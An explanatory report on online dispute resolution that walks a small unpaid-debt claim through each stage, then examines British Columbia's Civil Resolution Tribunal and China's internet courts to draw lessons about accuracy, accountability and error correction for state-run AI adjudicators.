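# What public online dispute resolution platforms teach about state-run AI adjudicators

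## How online dispute systems work and how to judge them

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute mainly through an online system, by negotiation, mediation or a decision. It grew out of an American movement of the 1970s for resolving disputes outside court. It took off in the late 1990s, when online marketplaces found that strangers trading with each other had disputes and no quick way to settle them. Courts and government agencies followed. Colin Rule, who directed ODR for eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, tells this history in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*. New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) notes in its *Online dispute resolution report* (2018) that the term has no single definition. Some systems combine people and software, and others rely on software alone.

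That difference matters to any state considering an AI adjudicator, a system that decides disputes or drafts decisions for a person to approve. Governments can draw on more than two decades of experience with online dispute resolution, but people still make the binding decisions in the best-known public tribunals. That experience is therefore useful only to someone who knows which steps software performed.

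### One claim, step by step

Suppose a customer never pays a house painter the last 400 dollars for a finished job, and a lawyer would cost more than the debt. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, describes a process for small cross-border sales and service disputes that fits the painter's case well enough. It starts with intake and diagnosis, followed by negotiation and then mediation. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, a final stage, such as arbitration, follows only if the parties have not settled. Enforcement and review come after that.

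At intake, the painter answers questions about the job and the payment, and software uses her answers to sort the claim. The European University Institute's *Standard ODR processes* (2024) describes advice portals that check whether a person has a right to file at all, which keeps out unfounded claims and clears up misunderstandings. In a small claim, the screening may require proof of a valid debt, according to the National Center for State Courts' *ODR Stakeholder FAQs*. A fixed questionnaire can do all of this without AI. Screening can still do harm, because if the painter is wrongly told that she has no case, she leaves without a decision to appeal.

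The system then has to notify the customer. Notices in American debt lawsuits are often hard to understand, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection and Court Sponsored Online Dispute Resolution in Collection Lawsuits* (2023), and a customer who does not understand the notice may not answer.

If he does answer, the two can negotiate. A working paper from UNCITRAL distinguishes assisted negotiation, in which the parties write to each other through the provider's system, from automated negotiation, in which each side enters an offer, usually a sum of money. In a simple automated design, neither side sees the other's offer. If the painter will take 320 dollars and the customer will pay 340, the offers overlap, and the program closes the case at the midpoint, 330, without anyone judging whether the paint was peeling. Other programs only suggest offers. *Parameters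 of Online Dispute Resolution* (Wing and Draper, 2022) gives the example of Smartsettle, which can propose the value of a counteroffer but sends nothing until the user chooses to.

When talks stall, a neutral person or program can help the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one. This is called facilitation. For example, a mediator can chat with the painter and the customer separately, and once they agree on, say, 350 dollars in two instalments, the software turns the terms into a court document. The European University Institute expects AI tools to give more of this help in future. A program that proposes 350 dollars has no formal authority, but a customer without a lawyer may well mistake the proposal for a ruling.

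If there is still no settlement, the case needs a decision. If the customer hasn't responded, this will usually be a default decision, based on his silence. Software can issue it easily because it only has to check that notice was sent and the deadline passed. A contested case is harder because somebody has to find out whether the painter did the work properly. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *The Path of a Small Claim* (2015), a proposal for an online court, allowed for some automated negotiation but left adjudication to online judges. Software can also do part of the work by drafting a decision for a judge. In *Recent Development of Internet Courts in China*, Fang describes watching a 2018 demonstration at the Beijing Internet Court in which software produced a simple judgment in about ten seconds. It filled in the parties, facts and legal provisions for a judge to check and amend.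 Whether the judge is deciding the case or merely signing the draft depends on how closely she checks it, which could be judged partly by how often she changes it.

The painter may win and still not get paid. A court platform can take payment online, and the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* notes that a court can enforce the result. A private body generally cannot take money from the customer's wages or bank account, so unless it already holds the money, the painter must go to court. Software can send reminders and draft the application for an enforcement order.

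The last stage is review. A full appeal can reopen the merits, while judicial review, a court's check on whether a tribunal acted lawfully and fairly, is usually narrower. Software can sort requests for review, for instance by rejecting late ones. The customer's chances depend a good deal on whether he knows why he lost, because he can't challenge the reasoning behind an order to pay 400 dollars if the order doesn't include it.

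### Who governs, and how much software decides

People often merge two questions about these systems, and the first is who governs them. A law sets up a public system, and a court, tribunal or government body runs it. A private system belongs to a company or association, and its power comes from a contract or terms of use. A certified private body is one that handles disputes under a public authority's license and supervision. A trade association's complaints panel for painters would be one if a ministry licensed and inspected it. *Online Dispute Resolution*, a Cambridge University Press text, recounts that private systems grew first, for business reasons. Its examples include ICANN, a non-profit that helps administer the internet and has its own policy for domain name disputes.

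The other question is how much of the work software does. Wing and Draper answer it with a scale:

- Level 0: no technology. The parties sit round a table with pen and paper, and this is not ODR.
- Level 1: separate tools, such as a video call, that do nothing to steer the process.
- Level 2: partial automation, for example a program that helps one side spot contradictions in its own demands.
- Level 3: an integrated system that makes suggestions, none of which takes effect until a person acts. The human is "in the loop".
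- Level 4: a system that moves the parties toward an outcome by itself, while a person watches and steps in to correct it. The human is "on the loop".
- Level 5: a system that runs on its own, with no chance for its users to influence the outcome.

In 2022 Wing and Draper knew of no Level 5 system in any court or marketplace. They stress that a higher level is not a better one, and they worry most about Level 4, because people who supervise a system that normally works get out of the habit of checking it. They also note that one dispute can move up and down the scale, so the painter might get an automatic claim number at Level 4 and then meet a human mediator at Level 1. A single grade for a whole system is therefore little help in judging an AI adjudicator, because the level that matters is the one at the step where someone wins or loses.

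Public and private dispute systems can each use people or software to decide cases. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is public and its human members decide, while some public benefit agencies have let software decide. A single company can also use both. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) reports that eBay staff ruled on buyers' escalated complaints, while software alone handled unpaid auction bids until a buyer appealed. So if a public tribunal with human members does better than an automated private platform, the comparison cannot show whether public governance or human decision-makers explain the better result.

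### Accountability, uptake and error correction

The political scientist Mark Bovens complained that accountability had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences need not be formal. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress. Openness alone is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine the information disclosed.

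A dispute system is accountable in Bovens's sense if it has a duty to give reasons, publish what it does and answer to someone able to change it. One measure of this is the share of decisions that come with an explanation, and whether outsiders can read those explanations. Another is who outside the system can review it, what they can order and whether they have ever used those powers. A marketplace that posts yearly refund figures does well on openness, but it is not accountable if no court, regulator or auditor can make it explain those figures.

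Uptake covers both the people who file disputes and the people they complain about. The measures are the share of suitable disputes that people file, the share of people complained about who respond (the response rate), and the share of filed cases that end in a default decision (the default rate). The first is the hardest to get because nobody records the disputes that people never file, such as when a painter writes off 400 dollars. Rule says that many people under pressure from work, care duties or distance give up on filing or defending a case.

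A platform can have a high settlement rate and still settle few of the disputes it was built for. In an invented example, 1,000 painters have a good claim, 100 of them file, and 60 of their customers reply. If 54 of those 60 pairs settle, the operator can advertise a 90 percent settlement rate, although it has settled only about one suitable dispute in twenty. High uptake can also mislead, because a court can achieve it by making its platform compulsory, without persuading anyone to choose it.

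Error correction means finding and undoing wrong decisions and fixing whatever caused them. Operators tend to report reversals, which are decisions that a reviewer overturned. A better but less common method is to have independent outsiders decide a random sample of finished cases again, including cases that nobody challenged.

### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

A system with few appeals looks accurate. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why it may not be. A tribunal makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and the losing parties challenge 200. Assume that a wrong decision is five times as likely to draw a challenge as a right one. If *p* is the chance that someone challenges a right decision, then

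9,500 × *p* + 500 × 5*p* = 200,

which gives *p* = 1/60, or about 1.7 percent, and 8.3 percent for a wrong decision. About 42 of the 500 wrong decisions reach review, and 458 stand.

Now give the tribunal perfect reviewers, who reverse those 42 and nothing else. Its annual report can truthfully state that parties challenged 2 percent of decisions and that reviewers reversed 0.4 percent. The real error rate is 5 percent. Keeping the 200 challenges and the factor of five, the number of wrong decisions could be almost anything:

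| Wrong decisions in 10,000 (invented) | Share of all decisions challenged | Wrong decisions that reach review | Wrong decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | about 10 | about 90 |
| 500 | 2% | about 42 | about 458 |
| 2,000 | 2% | about 111 | about 1,889 |

The success rate of challenges is not a reliable guide to the error rate either. In the middle row, 21 percent of challenges succeed. If losing parties were better at spotting mistakes, so that a wrong decision was fifty times as likely to draw a challenge as a correct one, 72 percent would succeed with the same 500 errors. In a real system, nobody knows how much more likely wrong decisions are to be challenged. Deciding a random sample of cases again avoids this problem. A sample of 400 would turn up about 20 errors, enough to place the true rate at roughly 3 to 7 percent.

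American health insurance offers a parallel, though it is not an online court. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people in the public Medicare programme, and treatment often needs the insurer's approval in advance. In 2024 patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The share of all denials that were mistaken may be lower, because most were never appealed and some appeals succeed only because a missing document turns up. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer may also give way to keep the case from an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's public rating.

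The HHS Office of Inspector General took a random sample of 250 denials from one week of June 2019 and had outside experts review the files. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, found that 13 percent of the denied requests met the coverage rules. According to KFF, 7.5 percent of denials were appealed that year and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, so appeals overturned roughly 6 percent of all denials. If the sampled week was typical, appeals corrected about half of the wrong denials at best. The Inspector General also made three recommendations to the Medicare agency for addressing the causes, and the agency carried out the last of them in July 2025, six years after the sampled week.

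Disputes with public agencies also drop out along the way. According to figures in JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), claimants took about 9 percent of 4.2 million British decisions on a disability benefit up to September 2020 to a tribunal. They first had to ask the department that made the decision to reconsider, and it left the award unchanged in 81 percent of those requests. The independent tribunal found for the claimant in 67 percent of the appeals it heard.

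Because of that gap, it matters who re-decides the cases. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, based on its own random checks. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Daniel Ho and David Marcus compared those checks with rulings by the court that hears appeals from the board. For the same decisions, the board's reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* shows that draft decisions randomly picked for review fared no better in court than the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later reported in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that it could not verify the board's accuracy rate for two of four years, and that the board had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors.

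### Unlike disputes

Even good figures from two systems may not be comparable. Rule warns that a parcel that never arrived is usually a simpler matter than a dispute with a landlord or an employer, and that marketplace users have shown they can use a website, which courts cannot assume of everyone. The mix of cases can also change a rate within a single programme. In KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage, appeals won approval for 36 percent of the contested stays in long-term care hospitals and 95 percent of those in skilled nursing facilities. If an operator's caseload shifted from the first kind to the second, its reversal rate would rise sharply even if it decided every case the same way. A fair test would compare one type of dispute, such as unpaid bills under 1,000 dollars in which both sides took part, and give a random sample from each system to the same outside reviewers.

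## British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public body in British Columbia, Canada, that has handled civil disputes mainly online since 2016. According to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*, it was the country's first online tribunal and now handles about 8,800 disputes a year. Software sorts claims, carries messages and stores evidence, while human members make the binding decisions.

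### Statute, members and money

British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012) set up the tribunal and limits it to certain kinds of dispute: small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, disputes in condominiums (which the province calls strata property), disputes within societies and cooperatives, and some claims about vehicle accidents. In January 2024 the province added claims about intimate images that someone has shared, or threatened to share, without consent.

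Most people with such a dispute have little choice of venue. Under the Act, a person generally cannot take a claim to court if the tribunal could hear it, although a small claim may still go to the Supreme Court, the province's higher trial court. A judge can also remove some cases from the tribunal, for example when its electronic process would be unfair to one side and the tribunal cannot remedy the unfairness. A growing caseload therefore does not prove that people prefer the tribunal.

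Parties usually represent themselves. They have a right to a lawyer in accident and intimate image cases, but in most others they need the tribunal's permission. A court can overturn a refusal. In 2020 the province's Court of Appeal quashed the tribunal's refusal to let a strata corporation, the body of owners that runs a condominium, use a lawyer against an owner claiming 26,000 dollars, according to Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. Court of Appeal quashes tribunal decision*.

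At the end of March 2025, the tribunal had a chair, five vice chairs, 12 other full-time members and 94 employees. The Lieutenant Governor appoints members by cabinet order for renewable terms of up to five years, and the government sets their pay and the tribunal's budget. The same government owns the Insurance Corporation of British Columbia, the car insurer that is the opposing party in many accident claims before the tribunal. This does not prove bias, but members whose terms are about to expire have some reason to think about who renews them, which makes review by independent courts more important.

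### From the first question to the decision

The painter whose customer owes her 400 dollars would start with the Solution Explorer, a free, rule-based tool on the tribunal's website. It takes her through simple questions and gives her legal information that fits her answers, along with help such as a template for a letter to the customer. If she wants to continue, it classifies her dispute and gives her the right application form. Nobody reviews her answers at this stage, but people decide in advance what each possible answer leads to, and vice chairs review and approve the content.

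After she applies, the tribunal checks whether her claim appears reasonable and within its powers. If staff think it falls outside those powers, she can withdraw and get her fee back, or ask a tribunal member to rule on the question. In 2024/25 the tribunal refused 207 applications at this stage. A refusal leaves a record that she can challenge, unlike a mistake in the Explorer.

Once she has served notice on the customer and he has responded, the two can negotiate on a private online platform. If that fails, a human case manager tries to bring them to an agreement. The case manager can require both sides to take part and can tell them how a tribunal member would probably decide. Nobody may pass that opinion on to the member. The case manager can send the member a recommendation, which may be a draft decision, only if the parties consent. The member must consider the recommendation but may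 reject it.

That consent rule is relevant to AI adjudicators that draft decisions for a person to approve, because a draft can sway the person who signs it, whether a case manager or software wrote it. British Columbia's lawmakers thought the parties should agree before a case manager's draft reached the decision-maker. A government could require the same agreement before software drafts a decision.

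If the painter and her customer settle, a member can turn their terms into an order that the courts will enforce. Otherwise, a member decides the case and must give reasons. The parties upload their evidence and arguments, and the member usually decides from these documents but can ask questions or hold a video hearing. If the painter wins, she can file the order in the Provincial Court, where it has the force of a judgment, but the tribunal does not collect the money for her. Intimate image claims skip the settlement stages, and a case manager helps the applicant prepare evidence from the start.

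The Act allows more automation than this. The tribunal may conduct all or part of a proceeding with "electronic communication tools", which include programs that respond to information without anyone reviewing the response at the time. But the Act also defines the tribunal as its chair and appointed members and makes it responsible for the final decision, and members make even the default decisions.

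### Who files, and who answers

In 2024/25 people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times, and the tribunal received 8,806 applications, about one for every four uses. The tool is anonymous, and the tribunal surveys only parties to a dispute, so nobody asked the other users what happened. The tribunal took the gap as a sign that many people had resolved their disputes on their own. Some surely did, but others may have learned that they had a weak case or written off the money.

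The tribunal was also counting uses, and one person can use the tool several times. If everyone used it twice, the 8,806 applications would come from about 17,600 people, half of whom filed. The inference looks weaker still when the Civil Resolution Tribunal's figures are split by type of dispute:

| Type of dispute, 2024/25 | Uses of the Solution Explorer | Applications | Applications per 100 uses |
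|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 20,596 | 5,737 | 28 |
| Strata property | 6,776 | 977 | 14 |
| Motor vehicle injury | 1,780 | 1,338 | 75 |
| Accident benefits and responsibility | 3,970 | 451 | 11 |
| Societies and cooperatives | 909 | 81 | 9 |
| Intimate images | 1,115 | 222 | 20 |
| All types | 35,146 | 8,806 | 25 |

Nine in ten people who used the tool for a dispute in a society or cooperative did not file a claim, compared with one in four of those with a motor vehicle injury. This gap probably reflects how the groups use the tool, rather than how often they solve their problems. A lawyer with an injury case, for instance, may open it only to get the form. The tribunal could cheaply find out what happens to people who don't file by letting users leave an email address and asking a random sample, three months later, whether they had settled, given up or gone elsewhere. Until someone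 does this, the share of suitable disputes that reach the tribunal remains unknown.

Applications have risen 66 percent since 2021/22, when there were 5,309. Small claims grew by 37 percent and account for less than half of the increase. Most of the rest came from motor vehicle injury cases. Some types of those cases had begun to decline by early 2025, as the tribunal expected after the province changed its accident compensation system in 2021.

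More than 99 percent of participants used the online services, although they could also use post, telephone or any of 65 government offices. Applying online is 25 dollars cheaper, and responding online is free. The figure covers only people who took part, so it does not measure how many people the online format deterred.

Respondents now take part more often. The share of small claims ending in a default decision or a non-compliance decision (one against a party who breaks the tribunal's rules or orders) fell from 39 percent in 2018/19 to 22 percent in 2024/25. In strata disputes, it fell from 12 to 4 percent. The tribunal says it has worked to improve response rates, and the decline is among the best results in its record.

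Still, the 22 percent is a share of all closed small claims, including those the parties settled or withdrew. Members made 1,044 default and non-compliance decisions and 1,081 final decisions in small claims that year. So in nearly half of the small claims members decided, at least one side had failed to respond or follow the process.

### A queue that grew fourfold

The tribunal has not kept up with its caseload. It closed 6,928 disputes in 2024/25, about 1,900 fewer than it received. Its open disputes rose from 1,972 in March 2022 to 8,044 in March 2025. At its 2024/25 pace, it would need about 14 months to clear them even if nobody filed another claim.

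The average time to resolve a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 277 in 2024/25. Intimate image claims took 58 days because the tribunal gives them priority, while strata cases took 352. The share of surveyed participants who thought the tribunal had handled their dispute in good time fell from 67 to 51 percent over those two years. A participant quoted in the June edition of the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) complained that the process was "closing in on 2 years".

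The waiting also makes the settlement figures harder to interpret. The tribunal reports that parties settled or withdrew 54 percent of the disputes it closed in 2024/25, up from 33 percent in 2018/19. It counts the two outcomes together, so a painter who received her 400 dollars would be counted the same way as one who got tired of waiting and withdrew.

The tribunal attributes the backlog to rising demand and limited funding. In 2024/25 it spent 14.6 million dollars and collected about 635,000 dollars in fees, a little over 4 percent of what it spent. Each closed dispute cost 2,109 dollars on average, about five times what the painter is owed. The tribunal cannot break that cost down by type of claim, but it says small claims generally cost less.

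Salaries and benefits made up 83 percent of the spending, and information technology, including the write-down of earlier investments, about 16 percent. Members are a minority of the workforce, and their pay, before benefits, came to roughly 3.2 million dollars, or 22 percent of the tribunal's expenses. A government that replaced every member with an AI adjudicator at no cost would still have most of the bill to pay, including the wages of the people who answer questions, check applications and help parties settle.

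Members can also have a lot of work, even though the process is called informal. In *Johnson v. British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal)* (2026), a B.C. Supreme Court judge noted that the tribunal had about 1,200 pages of material to consider. Software that helped a member navigate such a file might save more time than software that wrote the ruling on a $400 debt.

### Mistakes the tribunal corrects itself

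When nobody responds to a claim, the tribunal member generally assumes that the person the claim is against is liable. The most likely error is then that the person never received the notice, and the tribunal can simply cancel the decision and reopen the case. In 2024/25 it ruled on 83 requests to cancel default or non-compliance decisions and approved 73. Missed notice is generally the reason it cancels a decision. Its rules on delivering notice are looser than the courts', to make the system easier to use, and this leads to some of the mistakes.

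The 73 cancellations equal about 7 percent of the 1,097 default and non-compliance decisions made that year. The share of faulty decisions is probably higher, because someone who never received the notice may learn of the order only when the other side enforces it, and may not know that the tribunal can cancel it. A program that checked only whether notice had been sent would probably have issued most of those 73 decisions.

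From April 2019 to March 2022, the tribunal approved 158 of 368 requests to reopen cases, or 43 percent, compared with 88 percent in 2024/25. The tribunal may have become more willing to reopen cases, or people may have stopped making weak requests, but the approval rates alone don't show which.

Evidence can also go missing inside the tribunal. Canadian Lawyer's *Yates v British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal)* (2026) describes the case of Christopher Yates, who was contesting ICBC's decision to cancel his income benefits. In February 2026 he complained that the tribunal had excluded important medical evidence. Four days later a manager told him that, because of a staff error, four documents had not reached the member who ruled on his request for an independent medical examination. The member then considered the documents, left her ruling unchanged and had two of them passed on for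 the examination.

The correction was quick, but it depended on Yates noticing the gap, and the member who had made the ruling decided whether the error mattered. Yates had also gone to the Supreme Court. The judge declined to step in before the tribunal had finished the case and ordered Yates to pay ICBC's legal costs, although Yates had a modest income and was representing himself.

### Judicial review

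A party who thinks a decision is wrong has 60 days to ask the Supreme Court for judicial review. Losing parties once had broader rights. Slaw's *Go West*, a commentary on a 2018 bill, describes a system in which the Provincial Court could review small claims decisions and parties to strata disputes could appeal on a question of law. For strata disputes filed since January 2019, judicial review has replaced the appeal.

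How closely the judge reviews a decision depends on the type of dispute. In strata, society and cooperative cases, the law presumes that the tribunal is the expert, and the judge may set aside its findings of fact or law only if they are "patently unreasonable". When this test took effect, the Civil Resolution Tribunal (2021) explained that the phrase generally means plainly or obviously wrong. In small claims, judges decide questions of law for themselves, and set aside a finding of fact only if no evidence supports it or it is otherwise unreasonable. In every type of case, they also check whether the tribunal acted fairly. If a tribunal member misread the law, the painter would have a better chance in court than a condominium owner.

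Courts can still intervene under the stricter test. BC Injury Law quotes a judge who found it patently unreasonable for the tribunal to refuse to resolve a driver's claim against ICBC over who was responsible for a collision. The refusal would have left the driver with nowhere to take the claim.

In 2024/25 parties filed 33 applications for judicial review, and members made 1,598 final decisions. The ratio is 2.1 percent, but this is only an approximate rate of challenge. Some applications may concern decisions from the year before, and others may target rulings that the tribunal does not count as final decisions, such as the preliminary ones in Yates's case. Including default, non-compliance and refusal decisions lowers the rate to 1.1 percent. Neither figure measures how often the tribunal makes errors, since a party with a claim of a few hundred dollars has little reason to go to the Supreme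 Court even over an obvious error. The tribunal's annual report does not give the number of successful applications, but it summarises four selected court rulings, two of which went against the tribunal.

Strata disputes suggest that the rules for going to court may affect how often parties challenge decisions. Up to March 2022, parties brought 78 appeals and applications for review, compared with 1,563 final decisions, or 5 per 100. In the following three years, they brought 19, compared with 807 decisions, or 2.4 per 100. The province had made strata decisions harder to challenge, so the drop is poor evidence that the decisions had improved. The comparison is also rough, because the first period includes about three years under the new rules.

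#### The strata alterations case

One of the two rulings against the tribunal, from 2024, concerned a danger of deciding cases on paper. A strata corporation wanted a company to undo alterations to a unit the company owned. The company replied that the strata council's president had authorised them, and the parties disputed whether the president's signature on a 2015 letter was genuine. Without hearing witnesses, the tribunal member found the alterations unauthorised and ordered the company to reverse them at its own cost.

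The Supreme Court set the decision aside and sent the dispute back. The judge held that when the law makes people represent themselves, a tribunal must actively consider whether its procedure will get at the truth, and may need to hold an oral hearing even if nobody requests one. The tribunal member's reasons did not show enough thought about this.

The judge also found that the member should have asked who made the alterations. The owner had first said that it made all of them, but other evidence suggested that a previous owner had made some. The strata corporation argued that the order could stand because it covered only unauthorised work. The judge did not think it reasonable to make the owner rely on what the corporation had conceded in court about the previous owner's work.

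An AI adjudicator could easily make the same mistake. It might summarise every document in the file accurately and still decide unfairly because nobody had asked a necessary question. A person who checked its draft against the file could miss the problem too.

The duty to ask has limits. In another 2024 case, the tribunal relied on a homeowner's expert when it ordered a contractor to repay 3,000 dollars. The contractor complained that the homeowner had kept the contractor's expert out of the house, but the court upheld the decision. The contractor had never asked for an order to inspect the house, and the judge did not want to oblige the tribunal to suggest one, given its mandate to be quick, cheap and informal. Under the two rulings, members have to judge in each case whether fairness requires them to look further or they may leave a party to make its own case, with no formula that a programmer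 could copy.

#### The hot tub case

Another case concerned the meaning of "patio furniture", which a strata bylaw listed among the items allowed on roof-top balconies. The owners of one unit kept an inflatable hot tub on theirs, and in 2022 a tribunal member ruled that it qualified. The strata corporation sought judicial review and lost. The Supreme Court found that the member had properly considered earlier tribunal decisions, some of which treated being easy to move as a key feature of furniture.

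In 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed and substituted its own decision. In its view, asking whether the tub could be moved distracted from the ordinary meaning of the bylaw. The court noted that the bylaw allowed few items and that a hot tub holds water, which might drain in breach of municipal rules.

Two courts reviewed the same decision and reached opposite results, so judges can disagree about whether a decision is "plainly wrong." The B.C. Court of Appeal has explained in another case that judges on appeal review the tribunal's decision rather than the first judge's, so they can take a fresh view. Here the correction took about two years and two rounds in court, and few people would pay for that in a dispute over a balcony.

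The case also shows a risk of consistency. The tribunal took its emphasis on how easily a thing can be moved from its own earlier decisions, and each member who followed them could repeat the mistake. Software trained on those decisions would repeat it more reliably than any member. But because the tribunal had published its reasoning, the strata corporation could see the test and challenge it.

### Airline claims

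Courts also decide what the tribunal may hear. On October 30, 2025, the BC Supreme Court ruled that passengers must take compensation claims for delayed or cancelled flights to the federal Canadian Transportation Agency. In a public notice, *BC Court Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes*, the tribunal warned passengers that its members might now find they had no authority over such claims. It asked those with open cases whether they wanted to withdraw or continue.

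Air Passenger Rights, the non-profit that had brought the case, appealed. The Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's jurisdiction on August 26, 2026, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *BC Court of Appeal Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes* (2026). By November the tribunal was again awarding compensation. The Canadian Press' *B.C. tribunal orders WestJet to pay* (2026) describes a couple who were delayed overnight when their flight from Cancún was cancelled. WestJet argued that it had needed to do maintenance for safety. The tribunal found that the airline had lacked the tools for scheduled maintenance, which was within its control. It awarded each passenger 1,000 dollars, and the couple half of what they had claimed for alcohol.

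The ten months of uncertainty affected few people directly. After the 2025 ruling, iNFOnews reported that 35 people had taken Canadian airlines to the tribunal in the previous 12 months. That number could rise because passengers may now also assign their claims to third parties (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). An organisation that collected these claims would become a repeat player on the passengers' side and could add many cases to the queue.

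### What outsiders can check

The courts can hold the tribunal to account in individual cases. The tribunal also reports on its general performance each year to the Attorney General, who presents the report to the province's legislature, according to the *CRT Annual Report 2024-2025*. The government can respond by changing the tribunal's budget, but so far a tight budget has mostly meant longer waits for the parties.

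Anyone can read the tribunal's final decisions online and search them by keyword. The reasons can be detailed even in small cases. In a July 2025 dispute over cancelled flights, for example, tribunal member Pappin set out WestJet's defence that the weather was to blame and gave numbered reasons for allowing the passengers' claims.

But the tribunal does not publish default decisions or refusals to resolve a claim, and it keeps most intimate image decisions private to protect the people involved. Final, default, non-compliance and refusal decisions ended about 3,000 disputes in 2024/25, and the tribunal published roughly half of those decisions. Nobody argues the other side in a default decision, so a faulty notice or an inflated claim could easily go unnoticed.

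The best test of accuracy is to decide a random sample of cases again, but an outside researcher would also struggle to do this. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Access to Information and Privacy Policy* (2026), the public cannot see the parties' evidence or written arguments, and the tribunal destroys its records four calendar years after a dispute closes. The policy protects people who never expected strangers to read their medical or financial records. The tribunal could still give an independent auditor confidential access, but its annual report mentions no such audit.

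Even the parties cannot see drafts of a decision. If a tribunal with the same policy used AI to draft decisions, a losing party might have no way to learn how much of the draft the tribunal member had changed.

The tribunal also publishes monthly survey results, but they are limited evidence of participants' views. In 2024/25 it sent about 11,000 invitations and received 487 answers, a response rate of 4 percent. Of those who answered, 71 percent had filed the claim and only 20 percent had a claim filed against them. Eighty percent thought the tribunal had treated them fairly. In disputes that went to a final decision, however, the tribunal sent the invitation while it was still preparing the case for the member, so those people were not rating the decision. The August edition of the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) had just 28 responses.

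### AI rules for the parties

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's guidance page *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* tells people not to rely on tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot for legal information or reasoning, because the answers are often wrong or made up. The tribunal does not ban the tools outright, but parties must not cite fake cases or legislation in their arguments or submit fake evidence, including evidence that an AI tool has created or altered. Giving the tribunal false or misleading information is also an offence under the Act.

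A member who finds a party's material unreliable may give it less weight, and may order that party to pay the other side's legal expenses and compensation for the time it wasted. These rules apply to what the parties submit and do not cover members' use of AI to draft decisions, which some other tribunals forbid.

The burden of checking citations falls on people who mostly have no lawyer and may not be able to tell an invented case from a real one. The tribunal's searchable archive helps because a party can look up a tribunal decision before citing it. In a written process with 8,000 open disputes, the other party or the tribunal member still has to check any citations that a party doesn't look up.

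## China's internet courts

China has three internet courts. The one in Hangzhou opened in August 2017, and those in Beijing and Guangzhou followed in September 2018. All three are state courts at the lowest level of the system, with professional judges, and they handle nearly everything from filing to judgment online. Unlike the software at British Columbia's tribunal, theirs also drafts parts of judgments, but human judges decide the cases.

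*China's E-Justice Revolution* (2021), an article in the legal journal Judicature, compares the three courts to laboratories where the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, tries out technology and rules that can later spread to other courts. One motive is a shortage of judges. The average Chinese judge handled 20 cases in 1981 and 85 in 2015.

### Which disputes they hear

An internet court hears certain kinds of cases that would otherwise go to another low-level court in the same city. The painter from the earlier example could not sue there over her 400 dollars, because house painting is not done online. She could sue there if she had ordered paint through an e-commerce platform and it never arrived.

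The internet courts' jurisdiction, as set in 2018, covered 11 categories of case. The Supreme People's Court changed the list from November 1, 2025, and *Supreme People's Court Adjusts the Jurisdiction of Internet Courts* (Zhang, 2025) sets out its reasons. The internet courts no longer hear disputes over online loans, online copyright, product liability and familiar kinds of claim such as damage to reputation. They now hear disputes over data, personal information and privacy, virtual property and unfair competition online, and they still hear those over online shopping, online services and domain names. The aim was to give them new and complex cases and leave routine ones to other courts.

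The Beijing Internet Court no longer takes copyright claims as a matter of course, which limits what its early record can show. In its first year it accepted 34,263 cases, and 77.7 percent of them concerned copyright, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Internet Court's First Year at a Glance* (2019).

### What the software does

Under the Supreme People's Court's (2018) rules, every stage from filing to the announcement of the judgment normally takes place online, but the court can move a stage offline if a party asks or the case requires it. In 2023 the three courts held 99.71 percent of their hearings remotely, according to *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*, a report by the state broadcaster CGTN. In the Beijing court's first year, hearings lasted 37 minutes on average, and a case took 40 days.

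Nearly all the evidence is digital, and digital files are easy to alter. Suppose a photographer finds her picture on a company's website. She can pay a notary to record the page, but in a case worth 4,000 yuan (about 560 dollars) or less, the fee could use up the whole award. Instead, she can deposit a copy with a service that the courts recognise, for as little as 1 yuan. Software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds it to a blockchain, a linked record with copies kept by several institutions. At trial the software computes the hash again. If anyone has changed the file, even slightly, the two codes differ.

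A match shows that nobody altered the file after the deposit, but the judge still has to decide whether the file was genuine in the first place. The technology also mattered less than its scale suggests. After a year, Beijing's blockchain held 6.96 million entries, but courts had admitted evidence from it in only 14 cases.

The Beijing court also built a drafting system for five types of case. The system wrote all the text of standard documents such as summonses, and 50.3 percent of the content of 4,597 judgments, rulings and settlements. Judges wrote the rest. That percentage is a poor measure of the software's influence, because a single sentence on liability can settle a case, and the parties' names and the text of the relevant laws can fill half a judgment without affecting who wins.

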